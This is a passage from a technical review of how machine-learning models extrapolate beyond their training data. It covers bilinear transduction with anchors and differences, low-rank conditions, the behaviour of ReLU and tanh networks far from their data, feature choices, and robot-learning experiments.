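$$\sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} \ell\big(\langle f(x_i - x_j),\, g(x_j)\rangle,\; y_i\big)$$

3. For a new input $x$, compute its difference from each training input. Keep a training input as a possible anchor if that difference lies within a radius $\rho$ of some difference between two training inputs.
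4. Choose one of the possible anchors at random and output $\langle f(x - x'), g(x')\rangle$.

A thousand examples give 999,000 ordered pairs, though these contain no new measurements. The radius is necessary because a finite training set rarely contains exactly the right difference. If it is too large, the method accepts unfamiliar differences and the new input is out of support again. For predicting where a robot should grasp an object, Netanyahu and colleagues used the anchor whose difference from the new input most closely matched a training difference. For robot control, they set the radius at the tenth percentile of the differences. There they also chose a whole demonstration as the anchor, based on its goal or the object's mass, and then compared states at the same time step.

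The predictor takes the anchor's input, not its output. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026) describes the idea with the anchor's output instead, which can be too little information. If all we know about a point on a sine wave is that its height is 0.5, we can't tell whether the wave is rising or falling there, so we can't predict its height a little further on. We can tell if we also know the point's horizontal position, which is the anchor's input.

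Comparing every training example with every other can also make the relation needlessly complicated. Knowing the grasp point on one mug helps a lot in predicting the grasp point on a rotated mug, but little in predicting the one on a teapot. Netanyahu and colleagues therefore add a variant, weighted transduction, in which another network gives each pair a weight. The weights multiply the training losses and set the probability of choosing each anchor at test time. They also add a penalty term, because otherwise training could bring the loss to zero by giving every pair a weight of zero.

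Jung and colleagues use a learned method to choose the anchor for robots that work from camera images. They first restrict the candidates to demonstrations at a similar stage of the task. They then train a scoring network to give better scores to anchors from which the current predictor makes small errors on held-out data, and alternate between updating the scoring network and the predictor.

### Which functions have low rank in this form

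The guarantee requires $h_\star(x' + \Delta)$ to be a sum of a few products, each of a function of $\Delta$ and a function of $x'$. For an exponential, one product is enough, because $e^{x'+\Delta} = e^{\Delta} e^{x'}$. A sine needs two:

$$\sin(x' + \Delta) = \cos\Delta\,\sin x' + \sin\Delta\,\cos x'$$

For a polynomial $p$ of degree $d$, Taylor's formula gives $d + 1$ products:

$$p(x' + \Delta) = \sum_{k=0}^{d} \frac{\Delta^k}{k!}\, p^{(k)}(x')$$

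No sum with fewer terms can replace this one, because the derivatives $p, p', \dots, p^{(d)}$ all have different degrees and so none is a linear combination of the others. The same is true of the powers of $\Delta$.

| Function of $x$ | Products needed |
|---|---|
| $e^{ax}$ | 1 |
| $\sin x$, or $e^{ax}\sin x$ | 2 |
| straight line | 2 |
| $x \sin x$ | 4 |
| polynomial of degree 8 | 9 |
| $\lvert x\rvert$, or $e^{-x^2}$ | infinitely many |

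A known theorem identifies every function with a finite entry in such a table. *Perturbations of Cauchy differences* (Gselmann, Małolepszy and Matkowski, 2026) states it for the Levi-Civita equation, which requires the value of a function at a sum to be a finite sum of products. The solutions are the exponential polynomials, which are sums of terms that are each a polynomial times an exponential. They include sines and cosines because the exponents can be complex.

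Forecasters have long used the same fact by writing a time series into a Hankel matrix, a table in which each row is the series shifted by one step, so that each cell depends only on the sum of its row and column numbers. *Hankel low-rank approximation and completion in time series analysis and forecasting* (Gillard and Usevich, 2022) reviews the theory. If the matrix has less than full rank, the series obeys a linear recurrence, a fixed rule that links each value to the few before it. For a straight line, each value is twice the previous value minus the value before that. Forecasting then means filling in the missing corner of the matrix, which holds the future values.

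Most periodic functions have infinite exact rank, because they are sums of infinitely many sine waves and each wave needs two products. *On Multivariate Singular Spectrum Analysis* (2020) shows that any differentiable periodic function still has an approximately low-rank Hankel form. The rank also depends on which pairs one compares. If every difference is a whole number of periods, the new output equals the anchor's output, and one product is enough however jagged the pattern. If the pattern also grows by a fixed amount with each repetition, two products are enough. Weighted transduction can use this by favouring pairs that are close to a whole number of periods apart.

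Besides a low rank, the exact theorem requires embeddings no longer than the true rank. In their grasping and robot experiments, Netanyahu and colleagues used embeddings of 32 numbers for each output coordinate. If the true function were a sine, 30 of the 32 would be superfluous, $\sigma$ would be zero, and the theorem would give no bound. Success would then depend on which predictor training happens to find among those that fit the data, as in the earlier example with too much rank.

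### Checking coverage on an interval

If the training inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and we draw the anchor and the other member of each pair independently, then $(\Delta, x')$ has density 1 wherever $x'$ and $x' + \Delta$ both lie between 0 and 1, and 0 elsewhere. The region with density 1 is a slanted parallelogram on a chart of difference against anchor. To apply the theorem, we must fit three rectangular blocks inside it.

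Take differences in [−0.2, 0.1] for the first group and [0.35, 0.45] for the second, and anchors in [0.3, 0.5] for the first and [0.85, 0.9] for the second. Adding the ends of the intervals shows where the sums $x' + \Delta$ land:

| | Anchors 0.3 to 0.5 | Anchors 0.85 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Differences −0.2 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.65 to 1 |
| Differences 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 1.2 to 1.35 |

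Three blocks lie inside the training interval and the fourth lies entirely beyond it, so the coverage condition holds. If the distributions within the blocks are uniform, the smallest covered block determines $\kappa$. That is the top-right block, which has area 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 and so contains 1.5% of the training pairs, which makes $\kappa$ 1/0.015, or about 67. If the test pairs come from the fourth block, the test side of the condition needs only a constant of 1.

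The algorithm's rule for choosing anchors does not guarantee such blocks. Differences between training inputs run from −1 to 1, so for a test input of 1.3 the rule accepts every anchor from 0.3 upwards. If we put all these anchors in the second group, their differences, which run from 0.3 to 1, must go in the second group too. The only anchor from which all of these differences land inside the training interval is 0, because a difference of 1 spans the whole interval. A single point has zero probability under a uniform distribution, so no finite $\kappa$ exists. Each anchor and each difference occurs in training, as the definition of out of combination requires, but the four-block condition is stricter. Netanyahu and colleagues assume it separately, and in this example an engineer could meet it by accepting only anchors between 0.85 and 0.9 with differences between 0.35 and 0.45.

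### Why the guarantee ends one data width away

The blocks above are not the best possible. Let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the intervals of differences, $V_1$ and $V_2$ the intervals of anchors, and $s$ the lowest input that the fourth block reaches, which is $\min W_2 + \min V_2$. For the other three blocks to stay inside the training interval, we need

$$\min W_1 + \min V_1 \ge 0, \qquad \max W_1 + \max V_2 \le 1, \qquad \max W_2 + \max V_1 \le 1$$

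Adding the last two inequalities and subtracting the first gives a limit on the total width of the four intervals:

$$|W_1| + |V_1| + |W_2| + |V_2| \le 2 - s$$

Each covered block requires $\kappa$ to be at least 1 divided by its area. With a fixed total width, the best choice is to make all four intervals equally wide, which gives

$$\kappa = \frac{16}{(2 - s)^2}$$

For $s = 1.2$, each interval is 0.2 wide. One valid choice is differences in [−0.1, 0.1] and [0.5, 0.7] with anchors in [0.1, 0.3] and [0.7, 0.9]. This choice lowers $\kappa$ from 67 to 25 and extends the fourth block to 1.6 instead of 1.35.

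| Inputs in the fourth block | Width of each interval | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1.2 to 1.6 | 0.2 | 25 |
| 1.5 to 1.75 | 0.125 | 64 |
| 1.8 to 1.9 | 0.05 | 400 |
| 1.98 to 1.99 | 0.005 | 40,000 |

The intervals shrink to zero width at $s = 2$, because an anchor and a training difference are each at most 1 and so sum to at most 2. By symmetry, the lower limit is −1. The guarantee therefore ends one data width beyond the training interval in either direction. The robot's training goals span 50 centimetres, so its upper limit is 110 centimetres.

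The guarantee becomes weak long before that. For $h_\star(x) = e^x$, the factor that multiplies the training risk is about 11 million with the first set of blocks and about 5 million with the better set. For functions that need more than one product, $\sigma$ shrinks as well, because the embeddings hardly vary over a short interval.

Some of this weakness may come from the condition's four-block shape. For $s = 1.2$, even the best blocks contain only 12% of the training pairs, and the guarantee does not use the other 88%. Simchowitz and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to more general patterns of coverage.

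This limit comes from the method rather than the functions. An exponential polynomial of known rank has only a few free parameters, so exact values on the training interval determine it everywhere. A recurrence of the kind Gillard and Usevich describe can continue a series indefinitely, because it uses each forecast as the next data point, but errors accumulate. With the straight-line rule, an error of 1 mJ in the last known value becomes 2 mJ after one step and 11 mJ after ten. Bilinear transduction instead makes a single jump, and its difference network was not trained on jumps longer than the width of the training interval.

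### Subtraction has to mean something

The method needs the inputs to be described so that differences can be added and subtracted, and equal differences have comparable effects. Goal positions and masses meet these conditions easily. Camera images don't, because the pixel-by-pixel difference between two images is a poor measure of how far an object has moved. Netanyahu and colleagues mostly used positions and velocities from a simulator. For scanned objects, they reduced each cloud of surface points to 12 numbers describing its centre and three principal directions.

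Jung and colleagues take differences between the outputs of a visual network that others had trained on different data, so an anchor and a difference recover only the new image's features, not the image itself. Their proof therefore assumes that the correct action depends on the image only through those features, both in training and at test. No choice of anchor can recover information that the features omit, such as a dent in the table.

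Even when the input is a single number, the rank and the limit can depend on the scale. The theorem that Gselmann and colleagues set out holds for any commutative group, and positive numbers form one under multiplication. "Differences" can therefore be ratios, which is the same as working with logarithms. The function $\log x$ has infinite rank on the ordinary scale, but on the logarithmic scale it is a straight line with rank two. The robot's law, $10d + 100$, has rank two on both scales. But the training goals span a factor of six, so on the logarithmic scale one data width beyond 60 centimetres is 360 centimetres instead of 110. The engineer has no new data about long pushes and is making a stronger assumption, that the law holds up to 360 centimetres.

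When an input has several coordinates, some pair of training inputs must differ by the required amount in all of them at once. In the robot's original training set, where heavy objects were pushed only to near goals, some pairs of pushes differ by 0.8 kilograms and others by 40 centimetres. But in no pair is one object both 0.8 kilograms heavier and pushed 40 centimetres further than the other, because an object at least 0.8 kilograms heavier than another weighs at least 0.9 kilograms, and no object that heavy was pushed further than 30 centimetres.

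The theorem also concerns new inputs, not new outputs. *Known Unknowns* (2025) applies bilinear transduction to materials and molecules whose properties lie beyond the range of the training labels, and notes that the guarantees may not fully apply there. A material with record strength may have an ordinary input description, or one that differs from those of all known materials in an unfamiliar way.

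Ousherovitch and Wang extend the idea from inputs to whole tasks. In their example, someone has fired a cannon at speeds from 30 to 60 and needs the path of a shot at 65. The anchor is the entire recorded path at 60, and the difference is 5. When tasks vary continuously, they choose the training task nearest to the new one as the anchor. If nobody has recorded what distinguishes the tasks, they estimate it from a few examples of the new task. They stress that the method is not a universal solution, and that the new task must differ from known tasks by a kind of change that training contained.

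### Why this does not contradict the impossibility proof

The proof used two functions that agree on the training support and differ at a test input. Let the first be $e^x$ and the second be $e^x$ plus a smooth bump around 1.3. Both produce the same training labels on the interval from 0 to 1. Rewriting the inputs as anchors and differences adds no data, and every pair with $x' + \Delta = 1.3$ is still missing from training. A learner that must allow for both functions therefore faces the same lower bound on its error.

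Only the assumption of low rank rules out the second function in the two-function argument, and any finite rank is low enough. A bump that is exactly zero outside a small region is not an exponential polynomial, so adding it to $e^x$ raises the rank from one to infinity. Every other function that matches $e^x$ on the training interval but differs elsewhere also has infinite rank, because two exponential polynomials that agree on an interval have the same power series around any point in it and so agree everywhere.

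Netanyahu and colleagues make the assumption for all inputs, including those beyond the training range, and this brings in the outside knowledge. The assumption is weaker than a particular formula, since the engineer need not say whether the function is a line, a sine or an exponential. But it still requires the relation between the outputs of neighbouring inputs to hold where nobody has measured it. Suppose a rough strip on the table begins 70 centimetres from the robot and adds 200 mJ to any push that crosses it. The eight known cells at the start of this section stay the same and the rank-two rule still gives 900 mJ for 80 centimetres, but the correct answer is now 1,100 mJ.

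An engineer can compare the predictions from several anchors, since 80 centimetres is also 40 plus 40 and 60 plus 20. The bilinear form does not force these predictions to agree, and if they differ, at least one of them is wrong. But they could all agree and still miss the rough strip, because no training push crossed it.

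## Experiments on ordinary networks beyond their training range

Most engineers train networks without a rank limit, an anchor or a built-in symmetry. The training loss doesn't directly constrain these networks' outputs outside the training support. Those outputs depend on the architecture, the initial weights, the training procedure and how the engineer represents the input.

### Weights that training never changes

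A network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results together with a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Suppose one hidden unit in the robot's network computes max(0, d − 70), where d is the distance to the goal in centimetres, and the network adds 5 times the result to its prediction. The unit outputs zero for every training goal, since none is more than 60 centimetres away. Gradient descent changes each weight according to its effect on the training loss, so it leaves the 5 at its random starting value. At 80 centimetres, the unit adds 50 mJ to the prediction. If the starting value had been −5, it would subtract 50 mJ, and the training error would be the same. Many engineers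 use weight decay, which shrinks all weights during training and would pull either value towards zero. But this shrinking isn't based on data from long pushes either.

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) gives a general condition under which extrapolation fails. It fails when the network's output at a test input responds to small weight changes that have no effect on any training output. In the paper's experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits recognised seven of the ten printed digits fairly well and the other three poorly. Accuracy was higher where the network's output for printed digits responded to weight changes in a similar way to its output for the training images.

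### ReLU networks become linear

A ReLU network is made of flat pieces joined at creases, and a finite network has finitely many of them. Anyone who moves away from the origin in a fixed direction therefore eventually crosses the last crease, and from there the output is a straight line. This says nothing about how soon that happens or what slope the line has. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a more precise result for trained networks. For any direction $v$ and any $h > 0$,

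$$f((t+h)v) - f(tv) \to \beta_v h \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

The slope $\beta_v$ depends on the direction and the training data, and the network's average slope over the step comes within $\epsilon$ of $\beta_v$ at a distance of order $1/\epsilon$. The theorem covers two-layer networks trained with squared loss in the "neural tangent kernel" regime. In this idealisation, the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and is trained in infinitely small steps.

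Their experiments used ordinary finite networks with two or four layers. For over 2,000 combinations of data and training settings, they followed 5,000 random directions outwards from the edge of the training region and fitted a straight line to 100 predictions along each. More than 96% of the fits had an $R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 means perfectly straight. The main text says "always", but the 96% figure comes from the appendix. A true parabola over the same stretch would score roughly 0.95, so the 0.99 threshold separates straight lines from gentle curves.

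The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. With suitable training settings, they did extrapolate the sum of absolute values, which is linear along every ray from the origin. Bilinear transduction, by contrast, has difficulty with this function because |x| has infinite rank when x is written as an anchor plus a difference.

The robot's friction law is quadratic along any ray from the origin, since doubling both mass and distance quadruples the energy. The ray through 0.5 kilograms and 30 centimetres leaves the training support at that point, where the push needs 375 mJ. If the network continued from there in a straight line with exactly the right slope, it would predict 1,125 mJ for pushing 1 kilogram 60 centimetres, instead of 1,500 mJ. For pushing 2 kilograms 120 centimetres, it would predict 2,625 mJ instead of 6,000 mJ.

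Even when the target is linear, whether a network extrapolates correctly depends on its training data. Xu and colleagues proved that a network in the same idealised regime learns a linear function everywhere if the training support contains a connected region that meets every ray from the origin, such as a cube around it. In their experiments, errors were much larger when one input was constant in training or when some inputs were always positive. Linear regression can learn from positive inputs alone, but a ReLU network can also fit functions that bend, so it needs data in more directions to rule them out. Masses and distances are never negative, so the robot's data fail this condition unless the engineer shifts the inputs to put the origin inside the data.

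The origin matters because shifting all the inputs changes what the idealised network learns. In *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Kim (2025) studied new inputs close to the origin instead of far from it and found that the network extrapolates quadratically there.

Other activation functions extrapolate differently. Xu and colleagues found that networks did well when the activation resembled the target, for example when they used quadratic units to learn a quadratic. Two-layer networks of these units worked but four-layer ones did not, because stacking quadratic units produces polynomials of higher degree. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) shows that a single unit's behaviour can be a poor guide to the network's. Its GELU network diverged on both sides of the training range, although a single GELU unit, a smooth relative of ReLU, grows linearly on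 one side and goes to zero on the other. A network can contain units facing either way, so some can grow on each side.

### Networks that fall back on a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern in networks that process images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended to approach the "optimal constant solution", the best prediction a network could make without using the input. For squared error, this is the average training label. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each class, such as 10% each for ten equally common classes.

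They tested this on eight datasets with three loss functions. The shifts included noisy photographs, sketches of objects that the network knew from photographs, and product reviews by new users. To measure each shift, they trained a separate classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The easier this was, the closer the network's outputs generally came to the constant. The evidence from the reviews is weaker, because they kept only the reviews that the network had misclassified, and this selection may itself favour unconfident outputs.

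Measurements inside the networks suggest a mechanism. Training inputs produce signals that line up with the directions each layer's weights respond to. Unfamiliar inputs line up less well, so their signals shrink from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. Kang and colleagues found that the output from the biases alone was close to the optimal constant. Networks trained to predict their own uncertainty gave larger uncertainties for stranger inputs, so the effect isn't simply that all outputs shrink to zero.

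There were exceptions. Digit images altered to fool the network produced larger signals and outputs further from the constant. When a network estimated age from faces, its estimates moved towards the constant for blurred images but away from it for images with speckled noise. It estimated higher ages for noisier images, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

The constant a network falls back on is useful only if it is a safe answer. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict rewards of +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the average reward for naming any one of them is −3.5, which is worse than 0, so a network that falls back on averages abstains. On unfamiliar images, this network abstained more often and earned a higher reward than a standard classifier, which almost never abstained.

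The findings of Xu and Kang do not conflict, because they concern different shifts. Xu and colleagues made a few input numbers ever larger. Kang and colleagues changed the content of images whose pixel values stay within a fixed range, and their theory also assumes inputs of bounded size. One network can do both. Take a ReLU network with no biases except a final constant $b$, so that its output is $b + s(x)$. Multiplying the input by a positive number $t$ then multiplies the signal by $t$:

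$$f(tx) = b + t\,s(x)$$

Suppose a familiar image has a signal of 10 and a strange one has a signal of 0.1. The strange image gives an output close to $b$, as Kang and colleagues observed. Multiplying its pixel values by 1,000 would raise the signal to 100, and the output would keep growing linearly, as Xu and colleagues proved. Cameras don't produce such images, but an engineer who feeds masses and distances to a network can easily have inputs several times larger than any in training.

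### A sine wave learned from one period

In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) kept the network the same and changed only its inputs, which were either x or the two features sin x and cos x. They trained it on 128 noise-free points of sin x, covering one period from −π to π, and tested it on the next period, from π to 3π. The network had five hidden layers of 256 units, and its activation function was tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1.

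| Input | Learner | Error in the training period | Error in the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | tanh network | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| sin x and cos x | tanh network | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| sin x and cos x | linear regression | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| x | sparse polynomial | 0.0% | over 9,999% |

The errors are average absolute errors as a percentage of the average absolute value of the sine. The network that received x did far worse than predicting zero everywhere, which would score 100%. Predicting 1 everywhere would score 157%. Changing the features reduced the network's error by a factor of about 520, but this figure is rough because the 0.3% is an average over three runs that varied by about 0.3 percentage points.

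The first feature, sin x, is also the target, so the network only has to copy it, which linear regression does perfectly. The experiment therefore shows how much the output beyond the training data can depend on the features when the training error is the same, but not that a network can discover the right features.

A degree-nine polynomial matches sin x very closely throughout the training period, but at 3π the polynomial is about 796 and the sine is zero. When Aguilar and colleagues generated the training data from this polynomial instead of the sine, the sparse polynomial learner's error in the next period fell from over 9,999% to 0.0%. The tanh network that received x failed in both cases.

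The impossibility argument also extends to functions that agree only approximately in training, when the measurements contain noise. The sine and the polynomial typically differ by 0.0016 in the training period. If each of the 128 measurements had noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, no test based on them could identify the true function with a probability above about 54% both when it is the sine and when it is the polynomial. The actual experiment had no noise and its data did distinguish the two, so this bound doesn't explain why the network failed.

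### Comparing networks with physical laws

The tanh network's curve eventually levelled off. *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) proves that every tanh network with a single input must do the same. Far from the data, each first-layer unit outputs almost exactly −1 or 1, or a constant if its input weight is zero. The later layers then receive almost constant inputs, so the network's output approaches a constant exponentially fast. The argument also covers sigmoid units, which level off at 0 and 1.

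This constant comes from the shape of the activation function and need not equal the average label that Kang and colleagues observed. It can also differ between the two ends of the line. In the paper's informal statement, the levelling happens at the border of the training range, but the proof only covers inputs that go to infinity. How soon a unit levels off depends on its weights. For example, tanh(x/100) is still nearly straight at x = 50.

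Dakhmouche and Gorji contrast this with physical laws. The Navier–Stokes equations describe both smooth and turbulent flow, but a network trained only on smooth flow makes large errors on turbulence. They attribute the difference to "structural variability", meaning that a model's building blocks should satisfy different kinds of differential equations. For example, a sine satisfies a second-order equation, and they argue that no first-order equation produces oscillation.

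Their theorem does not establish this explanation for neural networks. It assumes that all of a model's building blocks satisfy the same linear differential equation with constant coefficients. The solutions of such equations are exponential polynomials, and tanh isn't one, so even a single tanh unit violates the assumption. The printed proof also has a gap, because it allows only a tiny correction at each data point but then assumes the corrected function fits the data, however large the original error was.

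For their experiment, they combined sigmoid subnetworks of different depths and compared the result with a standard network. The figures are mean squared errors beyond the training range:

| Target | Standard network | Mixed-depth network |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 1.172 | 0.082 |
| Complex periodic function | 1.592 | 0.416 |
| Quadratic | 0.218 | 0.149 |
| Tanh | 0.0018 | 0.0076 |

The mixed-depth network did better than the standard network on three functions and worse on tanh, which levels off just as the standard network does. On records from electrical equipment, it reduced the error by 23% over the shortest forecasting window but by only 1% over the longest. It still consists of sigmoid units, so the levelling theorem applies to it too, and its advantage on the sine can't continue indefinitely.

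Four functions and one set of records are too few to show that mixed depth helps networks in general. The levelling theorem applies much more broadly, though it doesn't cover ReLU networks. Having a formula doesn't guarantee success either, since the cube law for ships' fuel use failed at the speeds ships usually sail.

### Why features are assumptions

The features sin x and cos x place every number on a circle, where 0.5 and 0.5 + 2π are the same point. An input from the next period therefore lands exactly where some training input already lies, and an out-of-support input has become an in-support one. The same step fixes the answer. If a feature map $\varphi$ sends two inputs to the same point, then for any predictor $h$ applied to the features,

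$$\varphi(x) = \varphi(x') \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h(\varphi(x)) = h(\varphi(x'))$$

No amount of training can make the two predictions differ. If the truth were sin x + 0.1x, the correct output would rise by 0.63 with each period, but the prediction would stay the same. Aguilar and colleagues built the repetition into the map. The training data in the sine experiment contain almost no evidence about whether the function repeats, because they cover a single period, in which the map merges only the two endpoints.

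Other feature maps leave new inputs outside the support but make the function simpler. Kepler's third law relates the time a planet takes to orbit its star to its distance from the star and the star's mass. In logarithms the law is linear, but the logarithm of a large distance still lies beyond those of smaller ones. Aguilar and colleagues trained on 1,881 planets closer to their stars than half the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and tested on 481 planets further out. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.8%. A tanh network had an error of 79.0% on the original quantities and still 60.9% on the logarithms, because nothing made it continue in a straight line. (Astronomers often calculate a planet's distance from its orbital period using this same law, so part of the regression's success may be built into the records.)

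Xu and colleagues used features in a similar way to predict the motion of three bodies under gravity. They gave the network a term for the pull between each pair of bodies, which it could in principle have computed from the masses and positions in its input. With this term, the network had much less nonlinear calculation to learn, and it made smaller errors on unseen masses and distances. The architecture can also contain this kind of assumption. When they built "take the minimum" into a network for finding shortest paths, the rest of the task was mostly addition, and the network extrapolated to larger graphs with longer edges.

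More than one set of features can be suitable. In another test by Aguilar and colleagues, a network learned to recognise tumours in tissue images from three hospitals and was then tested on images from a fourth, which stained its samples differently. Its score was the probability that it rated a random tumour image above a random normal one. Adjusting the colours with a physical model of dye absorption raised this score from 0.754 to 0.984, and the share of the fourth hospital's images whose average colour fell in the main training region rose from 29% to 95%. Standardising each image's colours without modelling the dyes did equally well, scoring 0.987. Applying the same random colour change to every image lowered the score to 0.631.

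### Features that are nearly right

A feature map can be slightly wrong without training revealing the error. Aguilar and colleagues used a periodic function of two variables and set the features' frequency 10% too low, so that one period covers only 324 degrees of the circle. The features therefore map test inputs one period away to angles that are off by 36 degrees in each variable.

| Features | Error in the training range | Error one period away |
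|---|---|---|
| Exact frequency | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Frequency 10% too low | 0.004 | 0.258 |
| None | 0.012 | 0.554 |

The wrong frequency had the smallest error in the training range. Its test error was still lower than with no periodic features, but adding periodic features for only some variables can be worse than adding none. With four variables that multiply one another, periodic features for one, two or three of them gave test errors between 0.50 and 0.60, compared with 0.35 for none.

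Aguilar and colleagues tested whether three kinds of sequence network could find the right frequency by themselves, using labels that repeated along a sequence. When the position features had exactly the right period, the average error on later positions was at most 0.2%. When the networks had to learn the frequencies from a random start, the average error ranged from about 5% to nearly 100%, depending on the design and the period, even though the right frequency was available to them.

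Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data to compare candidate models, is also unreliable for this choice. In a test with slightly noisy data on half a period of a sine, it picked the periodic features over three alternatives in 81% of trials and a polynomial in the rest. Scoring the candidates on 100 measurements from the next half-period gave the right choice every time. But when the measurements came from a strip only 0.04 wide, about 1% of the training range, this check succeeded in at most 72% of trials.

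## Experiments on methods that compare a test input with a training example

Netanyahu and colleagues tested bilinear transduction, which predicts from a training example (the anchor) and the difference between it and the test input, on functions of one variable and on simulated robots. Other researchers have since applied the idea to recorded robot data, to materials and molecules, and to whole tasks. These methods often made much smaller errors than an ordinary network, but few of the tests met all the conditions of the theorem behind bilinear transduction.

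### Functions of one variable

In most of these tests, the training inputs ran from 20 to 40 and the test inputs from 10 to 20 and from 40 to 50. The furthest test inputs were therefore outside the training range by half its width. Ordinary networks fitted the training points but failed outside that range. Bilinear transduction correctly continued a zigzag and a more irregular pattern that repeated every 9 units.

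It also continued patterns that change as they repeat. In one of these, the pattern became taller each time, so that the output at position $v$ within repetition $m$ was $m\,p(v)$. Moving $k$ repetitions further along gives

$$(m+k)\,p(v) = m\,p(v) + k\,p(v)$$

This is a sum of two products, each of which multiplies a number that depends on the anchor by a number that depends on the difference. A bilinear predictor can therefore represent the relation between any two inputs that are a whole number of repetitions apart. A network with a built-in symmetry failed here because moving along the pattern does not change the output in one fixed way.

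When Netanyahu and colleagues moved the test inputs further from the training data, the predictions stayed accurate up to one data width away, the furthest the method can extrapolate. The theorem's guarantee is very weak near that limit, so the trained predictor was more accurate than the theorem guarantees.

The method was much less effective on a polynomial of degree eight, even though the test inputs extended only 0.6 beyond either end of the training range of −1 to 1, less than a third of that range's width. Netanyahu and colleagues attribute the success on periodic functions to symmetries that produce low rank. But rank alone can't explain the difference, because the polynomial needs only nine products and the zigzag needs infinitely many.

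A better explanation is conditioning, which is how much a small error inside the training region can grow outside it. Suppose the true function is a polynomial of degree eight, and a learner fits a polynomial of that degree that matches it to within 0.001 everywhere from −1 to 1. At 1.6, where the true value is 2.6, the error can be as large as 2.2. If the true function instead repeats with a known period, and the learner fits a function with the same period that matches it to within 0.001 over one whole period, the error is at most 0.001 everywhere.

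The products also differ in strength. For the zigzag, three products capture over 98% of the variation, so a predictor loses little by ignoring the rest. The polynomial's ninth product is barely detectable in the training data but matters outside it. With four equally wide intervals chosen to reach the region just beyond the training data, the smallest singular value of the top-left block is at most $7 \times 10^{-8}$. The theorem then applies only if the training risk is below $10^{-16}$, far lower than network training normally achieves. So although the polynomial has low rank and enough coverage, the guarantee is useless for it in practice.

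Netanyahu and colleagues built a function of two variables by filling a central square with random values and copying it to the neighbouring squares, reversing the sign of one of the two outputs each time. Comparing every pair of training inputs failed on this function. Weighted transduction, which learns which pairs to compare, predicted the new squares after receiving a few example pairs, but a bilinear predictor that took the two coordinates directly did not. The function had low rank only when rewritten as anchors and differences, although the test looked like an out-of-combination problem in the original coordinates.

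### Grasping, pushing and striking

The larger tests used simulated objects and robots. In the grasping test, the predictor had to find where to hold a mug, bottle or teapot that was larger than any in training, and turned and placed in new ways. In the other tests, it learned from demonstrations how to act, then had to reach a new goal or strike a ball of a new mass. The expert in this table is the policy that produced the demonstrations, and the figures are average errors outside the training range:

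| Task | Expert | Linear model | Ordinary network | Ordinary network with anchors | Bilinear transduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping, all three objects | – | 0.143 | 0.118 | 0.112 | 0.018 |
| Reaching | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Pushing | 0.012 | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.159 | 0.020 |
| Striking a ball | 0.105 | 0.609 | 0.469 | 0.495 | 0.149 |
| Moving a ball with a simulated hand | 0.035 | 0.337 | 0.331 | 0.409 | 0.147 |

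The network with anchors received the same anchor and difference as bilinear transduction, but combined them freely instead of through an inner product. On the pushing task, anchors reduced the error from 0.258 to 0.159, and the inner product reduced it further to 0.020. The gain from anchors alone is doubtful, because these errors are averages over several network sizes with one training run each, and they vary widely. When Netanyahu and colleagues fixed the network size and trained it three times, the errors were 0.355 without anchors, 0.337 with anchors and 0.022 with the inner product.

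On the reaching task, a linear model did as well as bilinear transduction, so this task gives no evidence for the more elaborate method. On the harder simulated hand task, bilinear transduction more than halved the ordinary network's error, but its error was still four times the expert's.

Some of the difficulty comes from the goals. In the pushing test, one coordinate of the goal ran from 0 to 0.3 in training and from −0.3 to 0 at test, so the test goals lay up to a full data width outside the training range. No single choice of four blocks covers that whole range. The hand had to move the ball equally far in two coordinates at once, with only 100 demonstrations to learn from. For a goal 0.2 beyond the training range in both coordinates, a suitable anchor must lie in one corner that contains about a ninth of the training goals, or about 11 demonstrations.

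The theorem also bounds the average error of a single prediction under a fixed distribution of inputs. A robot makes 100 or 200 predictions in a row, and each action changes the input to the next prediction, so even a small bound on the error of each action would not directly limit the final distance from the goal.

Other comparisons in the same paper qualify the results:

- **Object labels.** The predictor in the grasping test knew during training which objects were mugs, bottles and teapots, and compared only objects of the same kind. In a comparison with one fixed network size, the error was 0.027 with this knowledge and 0.068 without it. Weighted transduction reached 0.024, using 600 pairs that people had marked as suitable or unsuitable for comparison.
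- **One change at a time.** When mugs changed only in size, the error was 0.004 for both bilinear transduction and an ordinary network, and 0.006 for a linear model. When mugs changed only in orientation, the linear model's error was 0.005, half that of bilinear transduction. The large advantage appeared when size, orientation and position all changed together.
- **Sine features.** With a learned layer of sine waves at the input, bilinear transduction still did best on pushing, with an error of 0.014 against 0.113 for an ordinary network. But on striking, its error was 0.256 against 0.151, and on the hand the two were close, at 0.365 and 0.398.

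### Robots that learn from fixed records

In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything new during training. Most methods are conservative, meaning they discourage actions or situations unlike those in the records. *Compositional Conservatism* extends such methods by splitting each situation into an anchor and its difference from that anchor, both in the rule for choosing actions and in the estimate of future reward.

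The system also learns how to find its anchors:

1. It learns a reverse model, which predicts the situation that came before a given situation and action.
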